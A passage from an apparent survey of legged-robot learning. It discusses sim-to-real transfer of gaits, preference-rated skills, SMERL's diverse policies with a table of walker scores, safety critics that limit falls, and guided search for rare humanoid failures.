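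*CopyQuad* (2026) describes a clearer case with the ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot that learned five behaviours from side-view video. One training run for giving a paw produced a policy that tipped over in simulation, but only when the simulated motors were weaker than the real robot's. When the researchers limited motor strength to between 85% and 100%, the policies stayed up for longer in simulation. This is reassuring for a robot in good condition, but the earlier failure is a useful warning for one with worn motors.

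### Discovered skills and preferences on real robots

Recent work has moved discovered skills from simulation to hardware. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), a robot explored by looking for diverse skills while learning from task rewards. The researchers then trained the policy for 5,000 more steps with noisy observations and randomised physics. A real Unitree A1 leapt over a 46 cm gap, climbed onto a 25 cm platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 cm above the ground. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) also reports successful transfer to a physical robot.

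Extra training with randomised physics changes the gait, so earlier ratings no longer apply. A developer who wants both robustness and approval should do this training first and then have people rate the finished gait.

A gait can also change slightly when it moves to a real robot, even without more training. The ANYmal-D ran about 10% slower than in simulation, which *CopyQuad* describes as consistent with slipping feet. The paper claims only that the structure of each gait carried over, not the exact poses. A rater who cares about the order of the footfalls would probably still approve, but one who cares how far the feet stay from a ledge would need to see the gait on the real robot.

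*PROMO* (2026) lets a user change a robot's gait by setting weights for speed tracking, stability and efficiency. The paper calls these weights preferences, but they don't come from people rating clips. A real Unitree Go2 running a single policy took compact steps close to the ground when efficiency had a high weight, and lifted its feet higher when stability did. A user could reasonably choose the efficient gait on a flat laboratory floor. But if that gait lifts the feet only 3 cm, the robot will trip on a 4 cm doorstep, and the same weights will no longer reflect the user's values, even though those values haven't changed.

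*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) uses people's preferences more directly. To make a four-legged robot move expressively, a language model proposes reward functions, which the program then adapts to the preferences of non-expert users. A user's preference for a cheerful walk over a sad one is little evidence of which would keep the robot upright on a wet floor.

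These studies are encouraging about control. To test approval, researchers could have people rate a gait in simulation, move it to a real robot, and ask the same people to rate it again on several floors. If the ratings dropped even though the robot stayed upright, the experiment would show a loss of approval that counting falls would miss.

### Several ways to do the same job

Diversity might itself protect a robot against change. If one gait stops working, a robot that knows five has four left to try. This is the idea behind SMERL, the method that had access to the rater's formula in the round-room comparison. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained it in a single environment with the reward

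$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\; r_{\text{div}}.$$

Here $R$ is the total task reward for an episode, $R^*$ is the best total that a standard agent achieved, and $r_{\text{div}}$ is DIAYN's reward for being distinguishable. A policy receives $r_{\text{div}}$ only if $R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. In the locomotion experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 10% of $R^*$. All the rewards came from programmed formulas rather than human ratings.

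The researchers trained five policies each for a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for five time steps, or switched off some motors for up to 100 steps. The robot tried each policy for one episode and kept the one that scored highest.

SMERL was at least as robust as standard training in all three kinds of test, though every method failed when the changes were large enough. Another method trained a single policy against an adversary that pushed the robot. This policy handled forces and motor failures better than a single standard policy, but did worse with obstacles.

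The table gives scores for one set of five walker policies as the force on the joint increased.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
| 30 | 884 | 810 | 384 | 243 | 838 |
| 50 | 788 | 19 | 381 | 656 | 185 |
| 70 | 475 | 514 | 28 | 55 | 6 |
| 90 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 122 | 3 |

Without the force, the five policies are about equally good. At a force of 50, policy 1 still works well and policy 2 scores almost nothing, but at 70, policy 2 is the best of the five. These scores come from one training run, so another run may not repeat the exact pattern. They still show that neither performance in training nor a test at one force reliably identifies the best policy at another force.

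The robot finds the right policy by trying all of them, which can be unsafe. A walker that scores 19 instead of 855 has probably fallen almost at once. That fall does no harm in simulation, but on a real staircase the search for a safe gait could be more dangerous than the original change.

Kumar and colleagues also worked out when diversity should help. Their theory covers a changed environment if the best policy there would have been nearly optimal in training and would produce the same runs in both environments. This includes an obstacle on one of several paths, because the other paths work as before, but not ice across the entire floor, because the same actions produce different movements on ice.

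Ratings could weaken this protection. If raters approve only an upright trot, the robot may never learn the crawl that would have kept it safe on ice. HaSD rewards diversity mainly in where the robot goes, which is of little use if the robot goes everywhere with the same gait. SMERL's idea would help only if raters approved several ways of doing the same job, including some that look awkward on a dry floor.

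### Reusing an estimate of danger

A robot can keep what it has learned about falling instead of keeping spare gaits. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic, the kind of network that Kim and colleagues later used for box-handling skills. A simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, while a programmed signal marked each fall and no human rated its gait.

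The robot then had to learn to walk at 0.4 metres per second. The program rejected any action if the critic's risk estimate was above a threshold. If no action passed, it chose the one with the lowest estimate. The robot fell about 5% of the time while learning. A standard agent without the critic fell about three times as often.

In a second test, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25% after the first stage, and they report that the method also worked there. But extra grip is probably an easier change than ice, because it makes slipping less likely.

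The critic's settings also limit how far ahead it can detect a fall. Its listed discount is 0.7 per step, and the threshold is 0.1. If a fall is certain in six steps, the score is $0.7^6 \approx 0.118$, and the program rejects the action. If the fall is seven steps away, the score is 0.082, and the program allows the action. One step later the score will exceed the threshold, but by then the robot may be unable to recover.

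The researchers proved that the method keeps the risk below the threshold if the critic is accurate, some safe action always exists, the earlier training covered every state and action that comes up later, and the probability of moving into an unsafe state meets a technical condition. Covering every state and action isn't enough when the floor changes. Suppose the critic was trained on thousands of long strides on a dry floor and correctly estimates their risk at 0.02. On ice the risk is 0.6, but if the robot's sensors don't register the ice, the critic still estimates 0.02 and allows the stride.

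Even with an accurate critic, people would have to choose how much risk is acceptable. In another test, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long route around them. It took the long route with a risk threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. The right threshold may be different for a robot on a soft mat than for one carrying hot soup through a hospital.

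### Looking for the rare fall

If nobody knows which conditions will make a robot fall, testers can search for them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid whose only job was to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell in roughly one of every 110,000 episodes. A thousand random test episodes would have less than a 1% chance of revealing a fall. A 95% chance would require more than 300,000 episodes, more than the robot was trained on.

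Earlier, weaker versions of the robot had fallen far more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict which starting postures were dangerous. The search program drew many postures, tested the robot on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. Across five trained humanoids, the median search took 33 episodes. That was six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

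Retrying the postures that had caused falls in training was much less effective at finding failures. It typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one humanoid it found none. A robot can learn to handle the particular postures that once made it fall without learning to handle similar ones.

A search that favours dangerous postures finds far more falls than would occur in ordinary use, so testers have to correct for this when they estimate the true rate:

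$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Posture $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in ordinary use and $q(x_i)$ in the search, and $c_i$ is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. If a posture is 1,000 times as likely in the search as in ordinary use, a fall from it counts as a thousandth of a fall. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

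The method also helps choose between robots that all look safe. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random tests, 36 of them never fell, so those tests could not rank the 36. The guided search led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Raters comparing clips of approved skills would also struggle to tell the skills apart if none of the clips showed a failure.

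These falls happened with starting postures drawn from the same distribution as in training and with unchanged physics. The researchers count simulator settings among the things a tester can control, so a similar search could look for the worst combination of friction, weight and motor strength. It would work only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to how the finished robot fails, and a gait that first appears in the finished robot may lead to a different kind of fall.

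A programmed test of head height decided whether the humanoid had fallen, so again no person rated anything. People could judge the runs at the end of the search, because they can watch 33 runs but not 110,000. But the predictor needs many examples of failure before the search can start. For harms that no formula captures, people or a reward model would have to label those examples. Errors in the reward model would misdirect this search, as they would the regret-based choice of training rooms.
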